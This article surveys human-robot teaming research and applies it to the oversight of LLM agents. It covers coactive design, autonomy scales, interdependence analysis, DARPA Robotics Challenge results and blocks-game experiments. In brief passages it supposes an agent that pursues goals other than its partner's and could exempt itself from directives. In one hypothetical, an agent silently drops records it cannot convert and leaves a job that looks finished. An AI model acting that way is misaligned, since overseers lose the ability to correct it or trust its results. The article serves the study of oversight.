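# Human-robot teaming research on interdependence and the oversight of AI agents more capable than their overseers

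## Joint work between people and machines, and the question for AI agents

Human-robot teaming research studies how people and machines can carry out a task together. It builds on work about aircraft automation and remotely operated vehicles, and borrows from the psychology of teams and the study of conversation. Around 2010, a group centred on the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and Delft University of Technology argued that designers put too much effort into making the machine independent and too little into the ways people and machines rely on each other. Their approach, which they named coactive design, gave the field a new organising idea. It requires that each party be able to observe, predict and direct the other.

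Human-robot teaming researchers had in mind robots that needed help. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes one robot that could not reliably recognise a coffee mug and another that had no means of opening a door. Many people now oversee software agents that do the work better than they could themselves. How much of the researchers' advice still applies depends on what it assumed about the person and the machine.

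### Supervisory control and its ten levels

The older way of thinking came from undersea work. By the late 1970s, divers were close to the limits of safe depth, and nobody could build a robot able to work undersea alone. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined an intermediate option, in which a person remotely controls a vehicle with sensors and mechanical arms while a computer does some of the work. They proposed supervisory control, where a person gives the machine a task, the machine carries it out alone for a short period under restricted conditions, and the person watches and steps in when necessary.

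An operator could teach a robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box, then run the routine with one button. A stop button froze the arm. The operator could also pull on the control stick to take back control and finish by hand.

Sheridan and Verplank also set out a scale of ten ways to split a decision between a person and a computer. Their table ran to three pages, but most later writers know a condensed version. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprinted that version in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* to criticise it. In substance, it reads as follows.

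| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation once the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when it chooses to |
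| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

A coding agent operates at level 5 when it shows an approval prompt, asking the user for permission before it runs a command. Later researchers let systems move up and down such scales while running, under names like adjustable autonomy, but they still treated autonomy as a quantity that a designer raises or lowers.

Johnson and colleagues thought the picture was wrong, and several of their reasons matter for agents. The scale's original title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later users applied it to whole missions. Autonomy can also mean either self-sufficiency or self-direction. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without help, as when a robot vacuum cleaner cleans a room. Self-direction is freedom from outside control, and the Mars rover had little of it because engineers controlled it tightly. A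 single number hides this difference, because a machine in the middle of the scale may be able to do all of the work but do none of it without an instruction.

The levels also don't form a clean order. Fetching options may give the machine more power over the decision than choosing among them would, if it filters the list and the person has no other way of knowing what the options were. In the original wording of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the accompanying diagram of who does what contained no stop function. Somebody has to watch the machine while it works, and the scale didn't include that task.

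Their main complaint was that dividing up tasks leaves out the joint part of the work. If a designer lets the computer go from collecting options to selecting one without waiting for a request, the system moves up the scale, but the person loses the chance to steer the choice and the view of the alternatives. A machine that takes over a subtask changes what everybody else has to do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had made a related point about industrial plants, where automation could expand the problems with the human operator that it was supposed to remove. The 2011 article relies on argument and worked example, without measurements, and is most persuasive as a list of things a designer cannot learn from a level number.

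### Duets and common ground

Herbert Clark, who studied conversation in his work in linguistics, used the term joint activity for a sustained sequence of actions in which what one party does depends on what another does. He contrasted a solo with a duet. The notes on the page may be the same, but a duettist also has to follow the other player and be followable in turn. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) generalised Clark's work and added that two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and then staple the halves together are likewise working in parallel, not jointly.

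People working together need common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and can count on each other to share. Common ground lets them be brief. When a relay runner says "stick", for example, the next runner puts a hand back. Klein and colleagues argued that people have to keep checking and repairing common ground, because their understandings drift apart while they work.

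They illustrated the drift with a simulator study of airline pilots by Sarter and Woods. Each pilot had programmed the descent to one runway, including several altitude limits, when air traffic control switched the flight to the parallel runway. The pilot then entered the change. A human co-pilot would have known that the altitude limits still applied, but the flight computer deleted them, and the only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Only 2 of the 18 experienced pilots recovered before the aircraft broke the limits. Another 12 noticed the problem but could not recover in time, and 4 never noticed or never understood what had happened.

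Language models have made some of this easier because a person can now tell the machine what matters, but the models' fluency can mislead. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models took fewer of the steps, such as clarifying and acknowledging, that people use to establish that they understand each other. The models appeared to assume common ground. People add to the problem by giving models infrequent and poor feedback.

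Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe a problem that did not arise in the cockpit. Agents often work from plans and specifications stored in files, which can remain in use after the circumstances they were written for have changed. An agent reading last month's plan can therefore follow a constraint that no longer applies, whereas the flight computer dropped one that still did. Their framework draws on three small case studies, including one of their own team, and nobody has yet tested it prospectively.

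### What it means to rely on a partner

Johnson and colleagues turned these ideas into definitions engineers could use. Capacity is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources a party needs to do an activity competently alone. For example, a robot that fetches a drink needs to be able to plan a path and open the refrigerator, and it needs enough battery to get back. A party is dependent when it lacks some of the capacity that a situation requires. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage required or optional dependencies in joint activity.

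A blind person with a guide dog shows how the definitions work together. The person lacks the capacity to see, and that dependence exists before any dog arrives. A relationship in which the dog guides the person remedies it but creates a new dependency, because the person must now be able to control where the dog leads. That need arises with the dog and would end if the dog were no longer required. Delegating to an agent similarly removes one piece of work and creates another, which is keeping the agent working on the right thing.

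Some interdependence is hard: the joint activity cannot proceed without it. A robot too weak to lift a load, for example, needs someone to take the other end. The rest is soft: either party could manage alone, but the work goes better with help, as when one colleague warns another to watch a step or mentions that the rain has started. Johnson and colleagues had the impression, from experience, that handling soft interdependence well often separates great teams from good ones. If they are right, this matters a good deal for AI agents, because when an agent can finish a task alone, any case for involving a person during the work has to rest on soft interdependence.

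Both parties in a joint activity have to understand and influence each other, and the 2014 paper groups what they need to do this into three categories.

- Observability is how far the other party can see and interpret a party's status, knowledge and surroundings. Interpretation is part of the definition, so a complete log that nobody can make sense of provides little of it.
- Predictability is how far the other party can anticipate a party's actions well enough to rely on them when planning its own.
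- Directability is how far the other party can change a party's behaviour. It covers commands and vetoes as well as hints and warnings.

Each applies in both directions, so the machine also needs some view of the person. Johnson and colleagues warned that too much information can be as harmful as too little, and told designers to aim for enough of each to support the relationships they had chosen. Designers use their method to work out how much is enough. Common ground is still part of the scheme, and the relationships between the parties determine what it has to contain.

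This vocabulary is still in use. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) bases its questionnaire scales on joint activity theory. In governance, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out similar requirements. Its ten principles for managing the risks of agents include auditability, legibility, interruptibility and human oversight.

### Agents, overseers and three kinds of competence

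A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an LLM that uses tools, such as a browser or a terminal, to pursue a task over many steps. Its trace is the record of its reasoning text, tool calls, results and messages. The overseer is the person responsible for checking, stopping or correcting the agent's work.

In practice, overseers approve actions, interrupt, and answer questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the agent stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the person a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Much of this looks like the give and take that Klein and colleagues described, but it depends on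 the person having a preference or a correction to give.

Whether they do depends on what one means by competence, which can include doing the task, checking the result and deciding what is wanted. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), for example, an accountant who has never used Python tells the agent which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches the case the script gets wrong at the end of the month. The accountant cannot do the task, but can decide what is wanted and check the part of the result that shows up in the books. The accountant would miss a security hole in the same script.

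Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), leaving most of those to the agent. A model identified who made the decisions by reading transcripts, and the figures do not measure who was best placed to decide.

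Deciding what is wanted may be the hardest of the three to hand over, because the person is the only source of some of the information. Klein and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks a navigation service for the least confusing route. That route depends on which streets and landmarks the traveller already knows, so a better route-planner does not help until it has that information.

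A competence gap means only that the agent does the task better than its overseer could. It leaves open how well the overseer can check the work or make decisions. For example, a guide dog's owner cannot do the dog's part or check it by sight, but is still the one who knows where they are going. This arrangement works partly because of other features of guide dogs, such as their walking pace.

### What the older work took for granted

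These background conditions may not hold for AI agents. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can choose and revise its actions in ways that nobody can fully specify beforehand or fully verify afterwards. The paper is a commentary without new experiments, but it identifies a real change from systems whose rules stayed fixed until somebody altered them. Five assumptions in the teaming literature need to be tested to see whether they hold for agents.

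- *The human can do or judge part of the work.* The operator of the undersea arm could take the stick and finish the job. An approval prompt has a similar premise, since approval from someone who cannot evaluate the action adds little beyond delay.
- *The machine's signals reflect its real state.* The cockpit display told the pilots too little, but the missing indications did correspond to missing altitude limits. An agent describes itself partly in generated prose, and Lou and colleagues point out that coherent explanations can hide weak grounding in evidence.
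- *The machine accepts direction.* Klein and colleagues did not leave this entirely to the machine's good behaviour. They favoured policies that a separate mechanism enforces from outside, so that a buggy or malicious agent could not exempt itself. Such a mechanism protects only against the actions it covers.
- *Events move at a pace a person can follow.* A veto needs time for someone to read, think and object. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds, Anthropic found, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, speaks of agents working on a problem for hours or days.
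- *The machine shares the goal.* Joint activity theory builds some alignment of goals into the tacit agreement between partners. Klein and colleagues doubted that machines could fully enter such an agreement, and compared the best they could foresee to a young child on the team, literal-minded and poor at anticipating. A partner that understands the agreement perfectly well and works towards something else is a different problem.

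## How interdependence analysis turns teamwork into design requirements

To make a robot observable, predictable and directable, a designer has to decide what it displays, what it announces in advance and which controls the operator gets. Johnson and colleagues' 2014 paper sets out a procedure for making those decisions. The designer looks for ways the parties could rely on each other, chooses which to support, builds the mechanisms, and then checks how each mechanism has affected the rest of the system. Most projects go through these steps more than once.

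### The interdependence analysis table

The designer's main tool is a table, which Johnson and colleagues adapted from existing methods of task analysis. The work goes as follows.

1. *Break the task down.* The left-hand columns list the subtasks, in as much detail as the design needs.
2. *List the capacities each subtask requires.* These cover what somebody must know, sense, interpret, decide or physically do. One subtask often needs several.
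3. *List the possible teams.* Each option has a performer, who does the subtask, and one or more supporters. The designer then swaps the roles. A table for one robot and one operator covers the robot performing with the operator's help, and the operator performing with the robot's.
4. *Colour each cell.* A performer's colour shows how well that party could do the work alone. A supporter's colour shows what that party's help could add.
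5. *Read off the relationships.* The designer looks along each row for a performer who lacks something that a supporter has, for an unreliable performer whom somebody could back up, and for overlaps where help is optional.
6. *Write the requirements.* For each relationship worth supporting, the designer works out who must observe what, who must be able to predict what, and who must be able to direct whom.
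7. *Build, then check again.* A new mechanism can alter other relationships in the table, or add and remove them.

The same four colours have different meanings in the two kinds of column.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the work | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help, or the work cannot proceed |
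| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help, so the performer has to work alone |

For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds is orange as the performer for anything heavier, and a person who could take the other end is orange as its supporter. A robot that finds the shortest route much faster than a person can is green as that person's supporter, because the person would have got there without help. Green is easy to misread in the supporter's column because it marks the help the performer needs least.

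Johnson and colleagues check the supporters in a row even after finding a performer marked green, because a supporter marked green indicates soft, or optional, interdependence. A designer who only wanted to divide up the work could stop at the first green performer.

The scheme is coarse. Yellow covers every performer that is less than perfectly reliable, whether it fails once in a thousand attempts or once in three, and no colour shows how serious a failure would be. The colours also rate only ability, so a party that could do the work well but is pursuing some other aim would be marked green. Designers choose the colours by judgement, and the 2014 paper does not test whether two designers would colour the same task alike.

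### "Can I drive through?"

In Terrence Fong's 2001 doctoral research on remote driving, a robot navigated with occasional help from a person. When it could not interpret what was in front of it, it sent the person a question, such as whether the shapes ahead were rocks or whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

Suppose a designer is filling in the row for getting past an obstacle. The robot can steer around things, so it is marked green for steering. It sometimes misjudges whether an obstacle is passable, so it is marked yellow for that judgement. A person looking at the same scene can make the judgement more reliable, so the person is marked yellow in the supporter's column. The two yellow cells indicate a possible relationship in which the robot drives and the person helps it interpret obstacles.

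If the designer decides to support that relationship, it brings three requirements with it.

- *Observability:* the person has to be able to see the obstacle.
- *Directability:* the person's verdict has to change what the robot does.
- *Predictability:* the person has to be able to count on the robot to ask before it goes ahead.

Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question whenever the robot was uncertain. Other designs would also have worked. Johnson and colleagues judge a mechanism mainly by sufficiency, meaning whether it meets the requirements of the relationships the designer chose. The person helping Fong's robot did not need its full sensor log. When several mechanisms are sufficient, the designer can favour one that serves more than one relationship. Regular progress updates, for instance, also let a partner know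 when the job is finished.

Fong's solution depends on the robot recognizing when it is unsure, a capacity that is easy to leave out of the table. A robot that confidently mistakes a ditch for flat ground will not ask the person about it. If the person doesn't answer within the time limit, the robot acts on its own uncertain judgement, which is acceptable for some obstacles but unwise for others. Extra rows in the table could handle both problems, but only if the designer has thought of them.

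In Fong's model, help went only from the person to a robot with limited perception and reasoning. Johnson and colleagues added help in the other direction, and their table has columns for a machine stepping in for the person at any stage from sensing to acting. They were thinking of robots with human operators, but this addition becomes important when the person is the less reliable party.

### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

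The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, set up its Robotics Challenge to speed the development of robots for disasters such as the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant. In the opening round, a simulation held in June 2013, teams controlled a virtual Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. According to Robohub, the top six teams went on to the next round with a physical Atlas.

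Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. They faced three tasks, with five runs of each:

- climb into a vehicle, drive it along a road with obstacles, and get out
- walk across mud, hills and debris
- pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve

Details such as object positions and valve resistance varied between runs, and DARPA kept them secret beforehand. A run could last 30 minutes and earn four points. DARPA imposed a network delay of at least 500 milliseconds, and it limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions.

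The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) based its system on coactive design and accepted the penalty for using more data so that the operator could stay involved. IHMC came first in the contest with 52 points out of 60, followed by Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. The ninth-placed team scored 23. Keeping a person involved only slightly hurt IHMC's results on bandwidth and time. It scored 95 on bandwidth, where higher is better, compared with 99 for the best team, and only two of the nine ranked teams did better on time.

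The analysis for picking up the hose shows how the team made its choices. The table below puts some of its rows into words.

| Capacity | Robot | Operator | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Could not | Could do so easily on video | Had the operator mark it for the robot |
| Keep its balance while stepping | Could | Could add little, given the delay | Put a lot of work into the walking software |
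| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Let either one do it, with help from the other |
| Check the grasp | Could not | Could, given a good enough view | Let the operator look from any angle |

These entries changed as the system developed. The operator worked remotely and could not see the hose until the team built a video display.

When the robot took the hose off a table, its hand blocked its camera's view of the hose, so the team used the robot's sensor data to build a three-dimensional model of the scene that the operator could view from any side. In the five hose runs, the operator changed viewpoint an average of 34 times per run, and gave 87% of commands through the model and the rest through the camera view.

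The operator told the robot where the hose was by dragging a virtual hose over the picture of the real one. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid out of line, so the operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back. The virtual hose therefore provided both observability and directability, and the robot's software also used it to calculate where the robot should stand. The operator made 34 of these corrections after first placing the hose, and Johnson and colleagues thought that ignoring the drift could easily have made them fail the task.

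To command the robot's arms, the operator moved a virtual arm that turned green if the robot could reach the position and red if it could not, so the operator could predict the result before the robot moved. The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and controlled the joints individually, which is slow and awkward, for the remaining 1%. The team reported that three of the five hose runs would have failed without individual joint control, an option that a designer relying on usage figures would have removed.

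### Automating the hose task

The hose task was fairly narrow, so the team thought they might be able to automate all of it. They began with grasping and lifting. They recorded the commands from a successful attempt as a script and played them back without involving the operator. The script failed repeatedly. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the scripted playback gave the operator no chance to check it.

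They then had the script play one step at a time, with a picture of each action before the robot took it. This restored observability and predictability, because the operator could now anticipate the next action and verify the grasp. But the robot did not always put its hand in the right place, and an operator who spotted the problem could only abort the script and record another.

Scripts worked when the operator could change, replay or skip the next step. *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, 2017) describes how each recorded command appeared in the interface as though the operator had just created it, ready for adjustment. The team also recorded movements relative to the object, so a script still applied when the hose was somewhere else.

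The operator used about 10 scripts in each of the five competition runs, or 50 in all. Half of them ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused nine times to check the robot's progress and corrected seven scripted actions. Eight scripts still failed, but the operator recovered from every failure by retrying, adjusting or taking a different approach.

About one script in six failed, and a run needed about ten scripts. If the failures were independent and every script was essential, only about one run in six would have finished without a failed script (0.84 to the tenth power is about 0.17). The team still earned 19 of the 20 points for the hose task, so the chance to recover from failed scripts mattered a great deal.

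A coding agent's yes-or-no approval prompt is roughly equivalent to this operator's step-by-step preview. It lets the user see the next action and refuse it, but a user who can see what is wrong still has to start the agent on a new attempt.

### How much the win proves

A competition win is weak evidence for a design method. The contest had no control group, the teams differed in many ways, and the people who credited coactive design with the result had invented the method and built the winning system.

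IHMC also had strengths that had little to do with the interdependence analysis table. It tackled walking first because it came to the contest with its own well-developed walking software. It also designed its programs so that it could restart one without stopping the others, and later called this a major reason for its success. In one run of the hose task, the operator's interface crashed, but the team still scored full marks.

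The team also trained its operators hard. Anyone could try out, but candidates had to reliably score four points out of four and requalify whenever the software changed. The engineers built extra practice courses with steeper hills and several kinds of mud. Each operator specialised in one task.

The scores by task do not show which of these explanations is right. IHMC scored all 20 points for walking, where the operator planned the route, the software coloured risky footsteps as a warning, and the robot kept its own balance. It scored 13 of 20 for driving, where the operator steered with the arrow keys on a keyboard because the team had run out of time to finish its autonomous driving software. Six of the seven lost points came from the first two driving runs, in which the team had trouble getting the robot and the vehicle ready to drive, so the lower score may not reflect a weakness of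 plain remote control.

Johnson and colleagues attributed IHMC's score to resilience, pointing out that its robot fell 12 times and ran into many other problems. But IHMC and Worcester tied for the fewest falls among the nine ranked teams, and the ninth-placed team's robot fell 29 times, so IHMC's robot may have walked better than most. The comparison with Worcester gives the resilience explanation more support, because the two robots fell equally often and IHMC finished 13 points ahead. However, the published totals do not show where the falls happened or how much each one affected the score. IHMC had also prepared movements for rolling over, crawling and standing up, which depend as much on the robot's capacity as on teamwork.

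Johnson and colleagues conceded that a creative designer could have come up with the same mechanisms without their method. They claimed that the method has the advantage of being repeatable and providing reasonable criteria for evaluating a design. One team's success cannot establish either claim, because other designers would need to use the method on other systems.

The scripting episode is better evidence because the team, the robot and the task stayed the same while the operator's options changed. Even so, the paper has counts only for the final version. It gives no failure rate for blind playback or the step-by-step preview, only the team's recollection that they were frustrating. An earlier experiment by the same group, in which people worked with simulated robots to move blocks, has measurements for both sides of its comparison.

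The design also relied on the operator being better than the robot at part of the work. The team chose not to write software to recognise the hose because they expected it never to be as reliable as a person. This was a sensible decision in 2013, and it saved a lot of time in a nine-month project. By the last round, two years later, IHMC had added computer vision to help the operator locate objects. Any table like this one reflects what the machine could do when somebody filled it in, and it looks very different when the agent is more capable than the person in most rows.

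### Operator error in the physical rounds

IHMC finished second in both of the later rounds, this time with a real Atlas. The Trials, in Florida, had eight separate tasks. The team left out driving from the start because of its complexity and cost, and scored nothing on the ladder task, which it had never practised. The robot fell during the valve task because the operators had forgotten to make it stand up before walking, and a weak knee collapsed.

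The Finals, in the summer of 2015, combined eight tasks into a one-hour course. On the first day IHMC's robot fell twice and the team earned seven points out of eight. The robot fell on the cinder blocks because nobody had realised that a large step down needed the special settings the team normally used for such steps. When it fell on the stairs, the team was rushing, the software had a bug that testing had missed, and the robot was probably still affected by the earlier fall. The next day the operators worked slowly and completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds.

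Other teams had similar trouble. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations of what went wrong in the Finals. The top six teams all had major operator errors that led to a fall, a failed task, a reset or a long delay. Atkeson's group, which had entered its own robot, arrived thinking that robots were the problem but came to blame the operators, although it also credited them with the robots' good performance. Because the reports were voluntary and the teams were explaining their own mistakes, the reports can't be used to estimate how often operators err, but they do make it hard to treat the person as a dependable backup.

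The teams also had more in common than IHMC's account of its win might suggest. According to Atkeson and colleagues, no robot in the Finals was fully autonomous or fully under remote control. Operators typically pointed out objects, software planned the walking, and operators could correct the footsteps. Other teams had therefore reached something close to IHMC's arrangement, presumably without filling in an interdependence analysis table, though they had also had two years to learn from the winner of the simulated round. The convergence is encouraging for designing around interdependence, but it weakens the case that teams need the table to do it.

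Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) found similar evidence across teams in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, which related each team's interaction methods to its performance and critical incidents. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the operator's capabilities with the robot's, and when they combined sensor data in several displays with adjustable frames of reference. IHMC's movable view of the scene is one such display. These are correlations among a small number of teams, and better-prepared teams may have had better robots as well as better interfaces.

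The researchers drew conflicting lessons about how much control to give an operator. Atkeson and colleagues wanted interfaces with as few options and as little information as possible, and suggested that the best one might be a large green button for go and a much larger red one for stop. They also reported that operators across the teams wanted to control the robot at many levels, from the speed of a single joint to the choice of task, and to switch quickly between them. IHMC's experience with joint-level control supports the operators' preference. Sufficiency is the right principle here, but a designer cannot always tell in advance which rarely used control will be necessary. One compromise is to keep such a control available but out of the way.

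Two teams found ways to make up for the operator's lapses. For the Finals, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) gave its main operator a co-pilot, who read from a checklist based on mistakes made in practice and intervened when the operator was about to make one. IHMC collected data on this and concluded that it could prevent many failures. Atkeson's group instead used software that detected signs that the robot was about to push itself over and froze it, which gave the remote operator enough time to take over. The group credited the software with preventing several falls. In the table's terms, the operator was a yellow performer in both cases, supported by a colleague at IHMC and by the machine in Atkeson's group.

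All this took a lot of human effort. IHMC used four people to run one robot in the Finals: the operator, the co-pilot and two planners. Atkeson and colleagues observed that only people with months of practice could supervise these robots, and that even they made errors. The results are therefore evidence of how well expert crews could work with machines they knew intimately, and much weaker evidence of how well someone could supervise an agent by starting it and checking on it now and then.

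After the Finals, IHMC gave Atlas more to do on its own. In one demonstration, the robot found balls on the floor, walked over and picked them up without help. The operator could still see what it planned to do next, pause it, correct a badly placed footstep and let it carry on from there. Such a correction depended on an operator who could recognise a bad footstep before the robot took it.

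## An experiment in raising autonomy without support for coordination

Two years before the coactive design paper, the same group ran a small experiment that varied a machine's autonomy and held the rest of the task constant. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) asked whether a team keeps improving as its machine member gains autonomy. They expected the improvement to stop and then reverse if designers gave the partners no way to coordinate. Officials at the time assumed that the improvement would continue. The US Department of Defense, for example, promised in its roadmap for unmanned systems to pursue greater autonomy to improve performance.

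### The blocks game

The experiment used a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. It has nine rooms of coloured blocks, and players must deliver blocks to a drop zone in a set order of colours. A student and a software agent each moved a character around the same map. Each could see only the blocks in the room they were in, and they could not see each other.

The researchers wanted the agent to be easy to follow, so they gave it the approach they had most often seen human players take. It remembered everything it had seen and never made a mistake, which ruled out one common explanation for trouble with automation, that people trust a machine beyond its ability. To rule out another, that people micromanage a capable machine, the researchers offered only the highest-level commands that each version of the agent could handle.

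A player has to decide which block to go after and where to look for it. The four versions of the agent took over these decisions in stages.

| Version | What the person commanded | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| Single moves | Every step, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| Combined moves | Short sequences, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| Delegated search | Find this colour, or deliver that one | Which rooms to search |
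| Full autonomy | Achieve the goal | Everything |

The agent reported when it had finished what it was told to do and gave no other information, so under full autonomy the person had almost nothing to base decisions on.

Johnson and colleagues expected that raising an agent's autonomy would reduce the burden of managing it but increase opacity. Opacity is a team member's inability to stay aware of what another is doing and about to do. Performance should therefore peak at the point where the harm from a further increase in opacity equals the benefit of a further reduction in burden. The argument does not determine where that point is, and better support for coordination ought to move it.

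### Burden, opacity and performance

Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology trained until they were proficient and then played all four versions. Afterwards they ranked the versions by how demanding the agent was to work with and by how well they felt they knew what it was doing and would do next.

The researchers analysed the rankings with the Friedman test, which checks whether people agree more than they would by chance. If n people rank k versions, and R is the sum of the ranks one version receives, the statistic is 12/(nk(k + 1)) times the sum of the R² values, minus 3n(k + 1). With 24 students and four versions, a value above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level, and complete agreement would give 72. As autonomy rose, burden fell and opacity increased. The statistic was 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity, so the students agreed more about losing track of the agent than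 about how much work it saved them.

The number of commands also fell, which supports the players' reports of a lower burden. The opacity result depends only on their opinions, because the researchers did not test whether players knew where the agent was or what it was carrying. A player who had ordered every step was always likely to report feeling well informed.

As predicted, average completion time improved at first as autonomy increased and got worse at full autonomy, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues attributed this to noise, since times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a coordination error might waste 30 seconds. They also noted that full autonomy was not the fastest version for 83% of participants. That is close to the 75% expected by chance if the four versions made no difference to speed. With 24 participants, the gap amounts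 to two students.

The agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy rose, but the teams did not get faster. They still entered about the same number of rooms and delivered about the same number of blocks.

Errors appeared worst under full autonomy. The agent blocked the person at a doorway far more often than in any other version. The two players also wasted time carrying blocks of the same colour, because no goal used a colour twice. The experiment's design partly explains these results, since only the fully autonomous agent could choose a colour for itself and so duplicate its partner's choice.

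Players lost ten blocks by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them out of order. Five were lost under full autonomy, which Johnson and colleagues attributed to opacity, and three when the person commanded every move, which they attributed to workload. These explanations are plausible, but ten losses in 96 games are too few to confirm them.

When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose delegated search and 17% chose full autonomy. They also showed a significant preference for delegated search as a partner for another game. In explaining their preference, students said that they could anticipate the agent and described it as "automatic, but still have control". They also called it the "cleverest", although the fully autonomous agent could do more, and cited its low burden, although they had ranked full autonomy as less demanding. Keeping track of a silent partner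 may take work that people don't think of as managing it.

The experiment gives good evidence that when an agent picks its own tasks without communicating, the burden on people falls, they feel less informed, and coordination suffers. It doesn't establish that the team gets slower.

The experiment also lacked a version where the fully autonomous agent announced its plans. The researchers left out coordination support on purpose, so they could show what happened without it but could only infer that adding it would help. In the other three versions, the person chose the colour and therefore knew which one the agent was after. Giving orders was laborious, but it kept the person informed, and full autonomy removed that information along with the orders. A short message such as "fetching the red block" might have restored much of it.

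### What people tell each other in the same game

A second study gives some idea of which messages matter. *RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes games in which twelve people played in teams of two to eight, with no software agents, and talked freely.

About 60% of what people told each other was optional, meaning a team could have finished the game without it. The group calls this soft interdependence. People mentioned where they had seen a colour, or gave or asked for an update as somebody picked up a block. When the required order of colours was simple, they mostly discussed where blocks were and who should do what. When the order was more complicated, progress updates became the most common kind of message and the optional share grew.

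The agent in the first experiment sent neither kind of update. It also received none, so it could spend time searching a room its partner had already checked. The agent's play was "perfect" only given what it had seen itself.

The second study shows what people choose to say, but not whether saying it helps. Johnson and colleagues give no scores for these games, so readers can't tell whether the teams that talked more finished sooner. Some people must also have played more than once, because only twelve participants filled teams of six different sizes.

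### From a co-worker to an overseer

The student in the blocks game was the agent's co-worker. Both collected blocks in the same corridors, so when the student lost track of the agent, they got in each other's way or fetched blocks of the same colour. These failures wasted time, but the student could see many of them happen and respond.

Unlike players in the blocks game, a person who delegates a whole task to an LLM agent doesn't share a corridor with it, so the two can't bump into each other. Suppose someone asks an agent to move customer records to a new database and goes to a meeting. If the agent drops the records it cannot convert, the person still comes back to what looks like a finished job. It took them little effort, and they would probably rate the experience highly. Opacity has the same source as in the blocks game, but here its effect is that nobody notices the error.

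The blocks experiment could not have measured this problem, because its agent made no errors for anyone to miss. Its measures would also be misleading for delegated work, because the number of commands, idle time and completion time can all improve while undetected mistakes accumulate. Only checking the finished work against an independent standard would reveal those mistakes.

An approval prompt works a little like the commands in the less autonomous versions of the game, because it gives the person a chance to see each action. Turning the prompts off removes that chance along with the interruptions. But a person may click "approve" without deciding anything, whereas the student who ordered a red block had decided that the team needed one.

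### Later experiments with more autonomous partners

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) reports a larger test of the same question. Fifty people sorted books and filed documents alongside an agent in a simulated office. Some of the work needed both of them, since only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could fetch labels. Each person played three eight-minute games with one of five agents.

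| Agent's behaviour when something came up | Mean score | Average commands from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for a command | 206 | 30 |
| Asked what to do | 197 | 31 |
| Suggested an action and waited for approval | 203 | 19 |
| Acted, then informed the person | 211 | 16 |
| Switched between these to suit the situation | 220 | 17.5 |

The adaptive agent lowered its autonomy when, for instance, it was unsure which label the person needed. It had the best average score, but none of the score differences were significant. The two agents that could act without waiting accepted significantly more deliveries than the others. People often missed deliveries because the doorbell was outside their field of view.

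Unlike in the blocks game, performance did not dip at high autonomy. One likely reason is that this agent told the person when it changed what it was doing and obeyed if the person overruled it. That fits the interdependence argument, though the experiment had no comparison version in which the agent changed what it was doing without telling the person. When the agent brought the wrong label, people usually worked around it, for example by preparing the document that the label did fit.

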